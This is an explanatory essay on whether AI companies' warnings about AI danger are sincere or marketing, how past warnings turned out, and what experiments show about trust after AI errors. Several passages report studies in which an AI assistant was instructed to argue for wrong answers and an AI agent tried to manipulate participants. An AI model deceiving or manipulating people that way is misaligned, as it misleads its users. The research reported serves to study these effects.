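Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, is less concerned with who profits, and her criticism would apply equally to a warning from someone with nothing to sell. In a 2024 essay, *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she objected to calling machines "superhuman" for outperforming people at tasks. She argued that the word reduces being human to getting tasks done efficiently.

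### Insincere, false or profitable

The charge of fear-based marketing usually combines three claims: that the speakers don't believe their warnings, that the warnings are untrue, and that the company benefits from them. Proving one of these doesn't prove the others, though people often assume it does. A maker of burglar alarms who warns about burglars profits from the warning, but probably believes it and may well be right. OpenAI's staff could have sincerely feared GPT-2 and been mistaken. An executive who privately thought extinction was nonsense but signed the 2023 statement to gain influence over regulation would be insincere, but AI might still be as dangerous as the statement suggested. And an executive who exaggerates a danger to seem thoughtful may lose the company money by frightening customers away.

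A motive to warn does make a warning weaker evidence. Suppose that a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that the company would issue a warning 90% of the time if it were. If the company would also warn 10% of the time about a safe model, a warning should raise her estimate to

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 69%.

If warnings help sales and the company would issue one for 60% of safe models, the same calculation gives about 27%. (All the numbers are invented.) The warning is then very weak evidence of danger, but it is no reason for her to go below her starting estimate of 20%. She should lower her estimate only if companies warn more often about safe models than about dangerous ones. Many people who dismiss a warning as marketing seem to lower theirs without any reason to think companies do this.

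#### Do they believe it?

The best evidence of insincerity is that executives who warn about AI keep building it. In March 2023, Elon Musk and some other executives signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Kayser-Bril points out that none of them paused, and Musk announced a new AI company that July. This counts against Musk's sincerity more than the industry's, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter.

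Anthropic's standard reply to the charge of hypocrisy is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, companies that care about safety should be among those building it. Someone who accepts this argument can build a dangerous technology in good faith. But every competitor can reason the same way and always conclude that it should carry on.

The worry is much older than the products. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control eventually. In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI product to promote at the time, although he co-founded OpenAI later that year. Many people outside the companies share the worry. Zeteo paired Marx's essay with one by Nate Soares, who argues that the threat is real and has campaigned for a worldwide halt to the most advanced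 research. An AI company would not want its advertising to encourage such a halt. Fortune reported in April that Bengio thought Mythos's hacking abilities required urgent international cooperation.

A company's spending can also be evidence of what it believes. OpenAI reported that, in its own test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Such safeguards cost money and can annoy legitimate customers, so a company that talked about danger only as marketing, without believing in it, would have less reason to build them. But safeguards also impress regulators, and they are much weaker evidence than a refusal to sell the product would be.

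It is hard to believe that the warnings are all insincere, but a company can profit from sincere worries too. Hundreds of its researchers may be worried, while its communications staff choose which worries to publicise and when.

#### Do they gain from it?

Whether a warning works as advertising depends on the danger it describes. If an executive warns that AI could do the work of most junior office staff, employers hear a description of a product they are thinking of buying. A warning about hacking may persuade a bank that it needs early access. It is harder to see which customers would be attracted by a warning that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, though it might still impress an investor.

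A warning can also benefit one company at the expense of the others, or make money this year and lose it later. Ng cites a survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it, while in China 10% rejected it and 54% embraced it. He thinks such attitudes slow adoption and encourage restrictive laws. The survey can't show how much the warnings caused these attitudes, but if Ng is even partly right, the warnings have been poor advertising for the industry as a whole.

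Executives may also face personal risks. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, describes an April 2026 criminal complaint alleging that a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. Altman has since asked the public for a calmer debate about AI.

### How past warnings turned out

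Motives can't settle whether a warning is true, but some of the warnings are now old enough to check.

#### GPT-2

The fears about GPT-2 did not come true. When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The earlier restriction probably doesn't explain this, because two researchers had published a copy of similar size that August, and no wave of fake news followed.

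OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2 but roughly right in its broader forecast that language models would make deceptive text cheap to produce. In 2024 it reported that covert propaganda campaigns linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company had used its models, although it found little sign that this had won them a larger audience. Even so, anyone who had just seen what GPT-2 could write would have remembered the mistaken warning.

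#### Hacking

The warning that AI systems had become capable hackers was correct. It is also the easiest of these warnings to check, because the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with nothing to sell, tests the models itself. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts (AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say how Mythos would perform against a well-defended one.

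OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched that result, and the institute concluded that the gains were not confined to one family of models (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). By December, two of OpenAI's Astra models had solved the institute's hardest test, which has stronger security and no planted weakness, in every completed run (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test measured their capabilities without the resistance a member of the public would meet. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

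Whether the harm has occurred is a separate question. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in late September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency announced it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

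That rise supports the general warning more than it supports Anthropic's or OpenAI's descriptions of their best models. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. AI had made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper. A restricted release also makes the warning harder to judge later. If defenders use the head start to repair their systems, the attacks they prevent will not appear in the statistics, and the warning will look exaggerated.

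#### Biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Senate that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. The most direct evidence so far comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), which randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, and the difference was not significant.

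This result was evidence against the view that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a capable biologist. But with only nine successes in total, the trial could not have detected a modest benefit. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial help).

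Models also score much better on questions than beginners do in the laboratory. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) summarises the AI Security Institute's finding that models far surpass PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology. A trained scientist might use that knowledge where a novice can't, and the models have improved a good deal since the trial. It is still unclear whether the warning was right. Amodei's two to three years ended in July 2026 without any known attack of this kind, but he was forecasting an ability, and people who have it may not use it.

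#### Entry-level jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. Jones asserts that none of the industry's warnings, including those about jobs, have come true. It is too early to judge Amodei's prediction, because the period he named lasts until 2030.

Early research on AI's effect on jobs was mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The fall began in late 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared, but higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may explain some of it. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant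 effect of chatbots on earnings or working hours in the first two years. Young Americans in some occupations may therefore have suffered already, but a 13% relative fall in those occupations is much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs.

The record so far justifies neither believing every warning nor dismissing them all. The companies were wrong about GPT-2 and right about hacking, the warning that Altman mocked. None of this is much evidence about extinction, because there is no smaller version of that event to check.

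### Do warnings of extinction distract people from present harms?

Much of the anger at these warnings comes from a belief that they draw attention away from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether they do in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductory texts about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its present harms or its benefits, or to a control group that saw no headlines. Participants then rated different outcomes of AI.

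If the critics are right, people who have just read about extinction should rate present harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference the extinction headlines made, in points on each scale. The number in brackets is a P value, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. It is roughly the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. A dash means that the article doesn't give that result.

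| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
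| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not reappear in the larger third study. All the other differences were in the opposite direction, though usually too small to distinguish from chance. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

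The first row gives some support to the advertising argument. Reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. A sales pitch would also need to make people want the product or think it worth more money, and these results don't measure either.

The experiments measured what people thought right after reading a few headlines, so they can't show what years of such coverage would do. The participants were also recruited through a paid research website and were not a random sample of the public. Hoes drew a cautious conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

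Kayser-Bril's complaint is also mainly about politicians, who must divide limited time and money between problems. Voters can more easily worry about two problems at once. For this reason, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on regulation and research funding. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, looked at public and political debate and found the distraction claim largely unsupported, since attention to immediate problems had not decreased and had in some cases grown alongside talk of extinction. But attention to both could have risen simply because AI was in the news more, and present harms might have received even more attention without the warnings.

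The Zurich participants read their headlines without trying an AI product first. The experiments therefore did not test the advertising argument's central claim, that someone who has just watched a chatbot fail will see the next warning as a sales pitch.

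## What experiments show about seeing AI fail

The gap between advertising and errors can cause distrust only if a claim raises people's expectations, they notice an error, and the error lowers their trust. It can cause distrust of AI in general only if the loss of trust also spreads beyond the task that went wrong. Surveys can't separate these steps because people choose which products to try, so researchers use experiments that randomly assign which claim people hear or which error they see.

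### Does a claim raise expectations?

In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), von Felten, Müller and Schöning tested how false claims about AI affect people using an ordinary office mouse. Twenty-eight students clicked on targets in three rounds, using the same mouse each time. In one round, the researchers described the mouse accurately. In another, they falsely said that AI would predict and smooth the students' movements. In the remaining round, they falsely said that a sensor under the left hand would let AI adapt the mouse to the students' heart rate and sweating. Fake settings and a staged connection error made the claims convincing, and no student suspected a trick, even when an interviewer asked about deception at the end.

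Before each round the students predicted how well they would do with that version compared with the others, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). The average was 3.6 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for each of the supposed AI versions. They then performed almost identically with all three, missing between 8% and 9% of the targets. Their ratings of the work's difficulty and the mouse's usability didn't change significantly either.

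The students expected more from the AI versions and got the same performance, yet their ratings were not clearly worse. This suggests that satisfaction is not simply performance minus expectation. The version with the sensor averaged 73 out of 100 for usability, compared with 83 for the plain mouse, but only one of two statistical tests found a significant difference, and the other suited the data better. The students were not clearly disappointed, most likely because a mouse that works as usual produces no visible error. Some even described the "predictive" version as smoother or faster. However, with 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

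An earlier experiment did find that promising more led to lower ratings. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had 260 people plan a holiday with what seemed to be a chatbot. The replies actually came from a person who didn't know how the researchers had described the chatbot to the participant. Some descriptions implied little competence, such as by comparing the chatbot to a toddler, while others implied a lot, such as by comparing it to a shrewd executive. Participants who had read the humbler descriptions found the chatbot more usable and were more willing to adopt it, although the service was equally good.

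In a separate study by the same team, people choosing a system to try preferred those described as more competent. Companies therefore face a tradeoff, because the description that attracts the most customers also makes those customers harder to please. But when Khadpe and colleagues described the chatbot as warm, participants liked it more and talked to it for longer.

The results of the two experiments may differ because people can judge a conversation more easily than the effect of software on a mouse, and because the mouse users compared three versions in one sitting. Neither team made the product fail at its main task, so the ratings show only how a claim affects opinions of a product that works.

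### Do people notice the errors?

Many people fail to recognise errors when an AI system argues well. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on this. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first three experiments, the advisor was an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the condition, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, to measure how far people would still follow it. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation ("feedback") and others never did.

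The table shows the share who switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation, in per cent.

| Experiment | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, with feedback | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2, without feedback | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3, with feedback | 67 | – | 21 |
| 3, without feedback | 38 | – | 48 |

Participants learned to rely less on the bad assistant when they received feedback. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference, and the ten-point gap in the last row could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

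The figures for the third experiment are lower because the fifth conversation was about the participant's most confident correct answer. In that conversation, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The 67% is evidence that people can learn, but it is also a warning about trust, because four good answers had persuaded most of that group to give up something they knew.

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants' trust in the assistant usually started high and fell when they learned of its errors. In the first experiment, the share who deferred to the always-wrong assistant when it disagreed with them fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and trust the assistant more as it proved reliable.

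If this happens outside the laboratory, distrust should depend less on how often a system is wrong than on how easily people can notice its errors. A programmer sees within seconds that AI-written code crashes, and someone who wants to wash their car can tell just as quickly that a chatbot is wrong to suggest walking to the car wash. Someone who asks about a pension may not learn of an error for years. The same person could reasonably come to distrust AI on tasks where errors are obvious and rely on it too much where they are hard to notice.

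Showing sources may help people check an AI's answers, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a review of such experiments, notes that citations can also raise trust when the sources give an answer little support. Warnings may work better. In three experiments on medical decisions, Vicente and Matute found that warning people about an AI's possible errors made them less likely to adopt its biases (*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 2026).

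Even participants who knew the assistant was unreliable couldn't tell why. At the end of the first experiment, those with the always-wrong assistant rated the likelihood of two explanations on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.7 for honest mistakes and 5.9 for someone having told the assistant to mislead them. It had in fact been told to mislead them, but the same confusion could harm an honest company, because a customer who keeps seeing errors may suspect deceit when the product is merely weak.

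These experiments used short conversations with a model instructed to persuade, and most participants were psychology students. Few commercial assistants are wrong every time. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people need feedback to judge an assistant than of how often ordinary users are fooled.

### How much trust does an error cost?

The best-known research predates chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose between a statistical formula and a human forecaster. Participants who had watched the formula make forecasts were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the formula faster than in a person who made the same mistake, a pattern the researchers called algorithm aversion.

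*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* lists several proposed explanations for this bias, including that people expect algorithms to be nearly perfect and that they think an algorithm, unlike a person, will keep making the same mistake.

Four years later, in six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the earlier result, though the two seem opposed, because Logg's participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may begin with a favourable view of algorithms and then judge their errors harshly, which also fits the pattern Jones and colleagues found.

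Their fourth experiment compared an AI advisor with human ones, and every participant received feedback. An AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people in the last conversation, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. Human advisors with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%. A poor record reduced the AI's persuasiveness much more than a human's, but even the error-prone AI was about as persuasive as a person with a perfect record. The researchers didn't reveal who the advisor was, and about half the people talking to a human thought they were talking to an AI, so this isn't a clean test of attitudes to machines.

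Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how errors affect what people will pay to use an AI tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written instruction. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. A computer picked a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

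The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. More errors clearly reduced use, but bids fell by only six cents between the first group and the last. To someone who doesn't mind risk, a tool that works 90% of the time is worth 0.90 × $0.50 = $0.45 and one that works half the time is worth $0.25, so bids should have fallen by 20 cents.

Participants seem to have undervalued the good tool much more than the bad one. They had some reason to be cautious, because they now had to write the instructions themselves and the tool might not work for them. Still, the experiment gives no sign that one visible error destroys trust. People who had seen the tool fail half the time still bid about three-quarters as much as those who had seen it fail once.

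### From one task to another

When people see an AI system answer a question wrong, they are selective about which of its other answers they doubt. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The team had to train a program to find pairs that would change people's minds, and collected 18,972 responses in all.

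People evidently transfer what they learn about an AI system only between tasks that seem related, such as mathematics and physics. This would be sensible if AI systems had the same mix of abilities as people. Vafa and colleagues describe a model that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus, which students learn in between. Someone who sees its successes will probably use it for all three. If they use it equally for each, a third of its answers will be wrong. A weaker model that can do only arithmetic may make no mistakes in practice, because people quickly learn to use it only for arithmetic.

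The researchers found something similar with real models. When mistakes had serious consequences, the most capable models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would have chosen for them, because a short exchange had made people overconfident. An impressive answer can therefore raise expectations too high even without advertising.

#### Human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use human projection, the assumption that AI finds the same things hard as people do, to explain which failures spread. In their model, an observer thinks of an AI system as having a single level of ability within a subject, such as mathematics, and judges the difficulty of each task by mixing two things:

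perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI.

λ ranges from 0, for an observer who knows exactly which tasks are hard for AI, to 1, for an observer who judges AI entirely as if it were a person. Another assumption in the model is that failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and that succeeding at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding at an easy one. Teachers assume the same when they mark exams. This assumption misleads people about AI only when λ is high and the tasks that are hard for AI differ from those that are hard for people.

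Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to adults and to ChatGPT 3.5, the free version in August 2023. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and the average person 67%. But ChatGPT failed about as often on problems people found easy as on those they found hard.

Other participants then predicted how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person had done on particular problems. When a problem was ten percentage points harder for people, they expected a person's chance of success to be 6.5 points lower and ChatGPT's to be about 3 points lower, so they partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT. After seeing ChatGPT fail a problem, they lowered their expectations for other problems more if the problem it failed was easy for people than if it was hard.

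#### How much one easy failure should count

Probability shows how much this assumption can matter. Suppose that an observer thinks a new system is equally likely to be capable or weak, and that a weak system fails an easy task half the time. Suppose also that capable systems really fail such tasks 30% of the time, because AI is uneven. (The numbers are invented.) After one failure, the chance that the system is capable is

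(0.50 × 0.30) / (0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.50) = 37.5%.

An observer who judges AI as if it were a person may assume that a capable system would fail such a task only 2% of the time. The same calculation then gives

(0.50 × 0.02) / (0.50 × 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.50) ≈ 4%.

Someone halfway between them, with λ = 0.5, would assume a failure rate of 16% and arrive at 24%. All three observers saw the same error and reason correctly from their beliefs. They judge the system differently only because they disagree about how often a good system makes silly mistakes.

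More experience may not bring the observers closer to agreement. The table extends the example to several easy tasks, assuming that one result doesn't affect the next, and shows how likely each observer thinks it is that the system is capable.

| What the observer has seen | Assumes capable systems fail 30% of easy tasks | Assumes they fail 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| 1 failure | 37.5% | 4% |
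| 1 failure and 5 successes | 76% | 54% |
| 3 failures and 7 successes | 69% | 0.7% |

The last row is exactly the record one would expect from a capable system. The observer with accurate assumptions is now fairly confident in the system, but the other is almost certain that it is weak. Further use will probably make the second observer even more certain. Telling such a person to try AI again won't help unless they also learn that even the best systems sometimes fail easy tasks.

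Advertising could have the same effect as human projection. A commercial that shows only perfect answers encourages viewers to think that a good system hardly ever fails, which makes each failure look worse. This would explain why an exaggerated claim and an error could damage trust more together than either does alone, but it is a deduction from the example, not an experimental result.

#### Advice for parents

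Dreyfuss and Raux also tested human projection on Dewey, a real chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. Most of its answers are useful, but it sometimes misunderstands a question. The researchers collected pairs of real answers that parents had rated equally useless, but in which one misunderstanding was much easier to forgive than the other. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to install the seat is useless but understandable, while an answer about the best brand of baby food is bizarre.

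About 900 parents and expectant parents saw either understandable or bizarre errors, then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. Of those who saw understandable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw bizarre ones. Bizarre errors also reduced trust by 75% more. Only 3.3% of the people who saw understandable errors (roughly 15) and 1.3% of those who saw bizarre ones (roughly 6) went on to use Dewey.

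These parents saw only failures, like people who know a chatbot mainly from videos of its worst answers. The experiment suggests that the strangest clips damage trust the most, even if they are no better evidence of the system's usual quality than dull ones.

Human projection can also make people trust AI too much. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 math problems to either a person or an AI and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best plan was therefore to use AI only for the hard ones. But 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box". Many AI companies give their assistants names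 and a friendly manner, which may win trust at first but also encourages people to judge them by human standards.

### Why easy failures did not always hurt more

Anthis and colleagues expected to confirm that failures on easy tasks do more damage than failures on hard ones. In their diagram experiment, participants who saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who saw it fail on the most complex ones bid $0.25. The difference could well be due to chance.

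A big effect on bids is unlikely, given the size of the bidding study's sample. The bizarre errors in the parenting experiment reduced the share of people choosing the chatbot by about a fifth. Cutting bids by a fifth would have lowered them by about five cents, a difference the bidding study had a good chance of detecting.

The disagreement may come partly from what the researchers measured. Anthis and colleagues also asked participants before and after the experiment how useful they expected AI to be, and on this measure easy failures did slightly more harm. Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics results were also about beliefs. People may think less of a tool that fails at something simple but still pay nearly as much to use it when they can see what it is good for. But the parents changed their choices as well as their beliefs, so this can't be the whole explanation.

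The errors also differed in how predictable they were. A participant who watched the tool fail on small diagrams and succeed on large ones could learn the pattern and bid accordingly. Anthis and colleagues compare this to a calculator, which people trust because they know what it can do, even though it is very unlike a person. A parent who has seen a question about car seats answered with advice on baby food cannot tell when the next such error will come. If this is right, people mind unpredictable failures more than failures on easy tasks, though in ordinary use the two often occur together. Anthis and colleagues propose testing this by making the pattern of errors harder to spot.

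Another possibility is that people have learned since 2023 that AI's abilities are uneven. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw the AI fail at five easy tasks bid significantly less than those who saw it fail at five hard ones. Participants who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and made many others like it, so the result needs to be replicated. But it would fit the idea that human projection fades as people hear more about AI's odd failures.

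The evidence is therefore good that human projection affects what people believe about AI, and mixed on whether it changes what they do.

### From one system to another

For one failure to cause distrust of AI as a whole, people must also generalise from the system that failed to systems made by other organisations. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on this, with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care dropped from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes, and the second group rated a person doing that job. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.3 for the Kentucky algorithm and 4.8 for the Kentucky person.

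The difference was about half a point in two similar experiments, one with a sample matched to the American population and one with people who worked or had trained in technology. It came from a belief that algorithms are much alike. Participants who scored well on a test of knowledge about AI were no less likely to generalise. But the difference disappeared when the researchers told people that the algorithms involved had little in common.

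This supports the earlier suggestion that companies selling "AI" share a reputation, though half a point is a modest effect. The result also suggests that a company with a better product may be able to limit the damage by explaining how its product differs from the one that failed. However, Longoni and colleagues studied government decisions that participants had read about, not commercial products they had watched fail.

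One AI agent's bad motives may also spread distrust to AI in general. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to an AI agent that tried to manipulate them, and some saw warnings that exposed its tactics. Those who saw the warnings rated its good intentions much lower, at 3.5 on average compared with 5.0 for the others. They also rated it as less ethical and less reliable, while their opinion of its capability fell less. By the end of the study, both groups trusted AI in general less than they had at the start, at least for the moment. Everyone had been told about the manipulation by then, so the decline may have come from the explanation as much as from the conversation.

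### Winning trust back

A good record should eventually restore trust, but how quickly depends on what people assume. In the example above, the observer with accurate assumptions needs two successes after a failure before again believing that the system is more likely to be capable than weak. The observer who assumes that good systems almost never fail needs five in a row.

Experiments also suggest that trust returns slowly, particularly after a confident error. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues had people bet on whether an AI's answers were correct, using its stated confidence as a guide. A few confident wrong answers damaged trust, and it recovered very slowly. Such an answer is a small overclaim, because the stated confidence is higher than the AI's performance justifies. But this overclaim came from the AI itself,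 and the participants were betting on its answers rather than judging a company.

Giving people some control can make them more tolerant of an algorithm's mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. A user who can correct a draft before sending it has less to lose from the next mistake, even if they don't believe the algorithm has improved. Longoni and colleagues also cite research in which people penalised an algorithm's errors no more than a person's if they knew that the algorithm could learn.

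Chatbots usually respond to a complaint with an apology. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a fictional user pointed it out. Participants then chose between apologies, and generally preferred one that explained what had gone wrong to a bare "I'm sorry" or an expression of sympathy. But they preferred sympathy after a biased answer about careers for women, and had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a source.

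The experiment measured which apology people liked but didn't test whether it restored their trust in the chatbot. The mistakes also didn't affect the participants themselves, and the chatbot always gave a good answer afterward, which is often the difficult part. Earlier robot studies reviewed by Ashktorab and colleagues come closer to measuring trust. People rated robots as more capable when an apology came with a plan to fix the error, and they trusted robots that accepted responsibility more than robots that blamed something else.

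None of this research deals with an apology from a company that made a false claim. *Promises and Lies* suggests that trust would be harder to restore in that case, since participants in its money game never fully regained their trust in a partner who had deceived them. If customers can't tell an error from a deception, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, some will treat an honest failure as a deception and find it harder to forgive.

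### The missing experiment

A short literature search found no experiment that varied both a company's claims about an AI product and whether the product later failed, then measured trust in the company. The steps described above rest on separate findings from different people using different products. Those findings don't establish that the two-point rise in expectations for a mouse would make a chatbot's errors more damaging.

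Some studies come close to testing how a gap between advertised and observed performance affects trust. Khadpe and colleagues varied the description of a chatbot but kept the quality of its service the same, and asked participants about the chatbot rather than its maker. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach varied both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed. Both affected people's trust in the model, and the effect of the stated accuracy could change once people had seen the model at work. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) summarises a related study in which stated and observed accuracy again mattered, but the model's confidence in each prediction had little effect. These last two studies used accuracy figures rather than advertisements, and participants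 had no company to blame if the figures were wrong.

The distinction between trust in a product and trust in the company matters because the overclaiming argument is about companies. A customer who catches an error learns something about the product, and if the product's description was exaggerated, she also learns something about the people who wrote it. If customers reason this way, the same error should reduce trust in the company more when the claim was bigger, even if trust in the product falls equally.

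To test whether ambitious claims make AI failures more damaging to trust, researchers would have to compare how much a failure reduces trust after a modest claim with how much it does after an ambitious one. In a simple design with four equal groups, one for each combination of claim and outcome, detecting that difference takes about four times as many participants as detecting an equally large effect of failure alone. This may help explain why such experiments are hard to find.

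## How news and social media carry claims and failures

In most of the experiments above, participants read the claim or saw the error themselves, but in ordinary life people often hear about both from someone else. Many people know that Google's search engine once recommended putting glue on pizza, but few of them saw the answer on their own screens. People's expectations of AI therefore depend partly on which claims and failures others pass on.

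### How a small event becomes a big one

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, asked why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause great alarm, while serious ones, such as smoking or radon in houses, may cause little. They argued that news of an event passes through a series of "amplification stations", which include scientists, news organisations, campaign groups, public agencies and friends. Each station takes in only part of the information, strengthens or weakens it, and passes on a new version.

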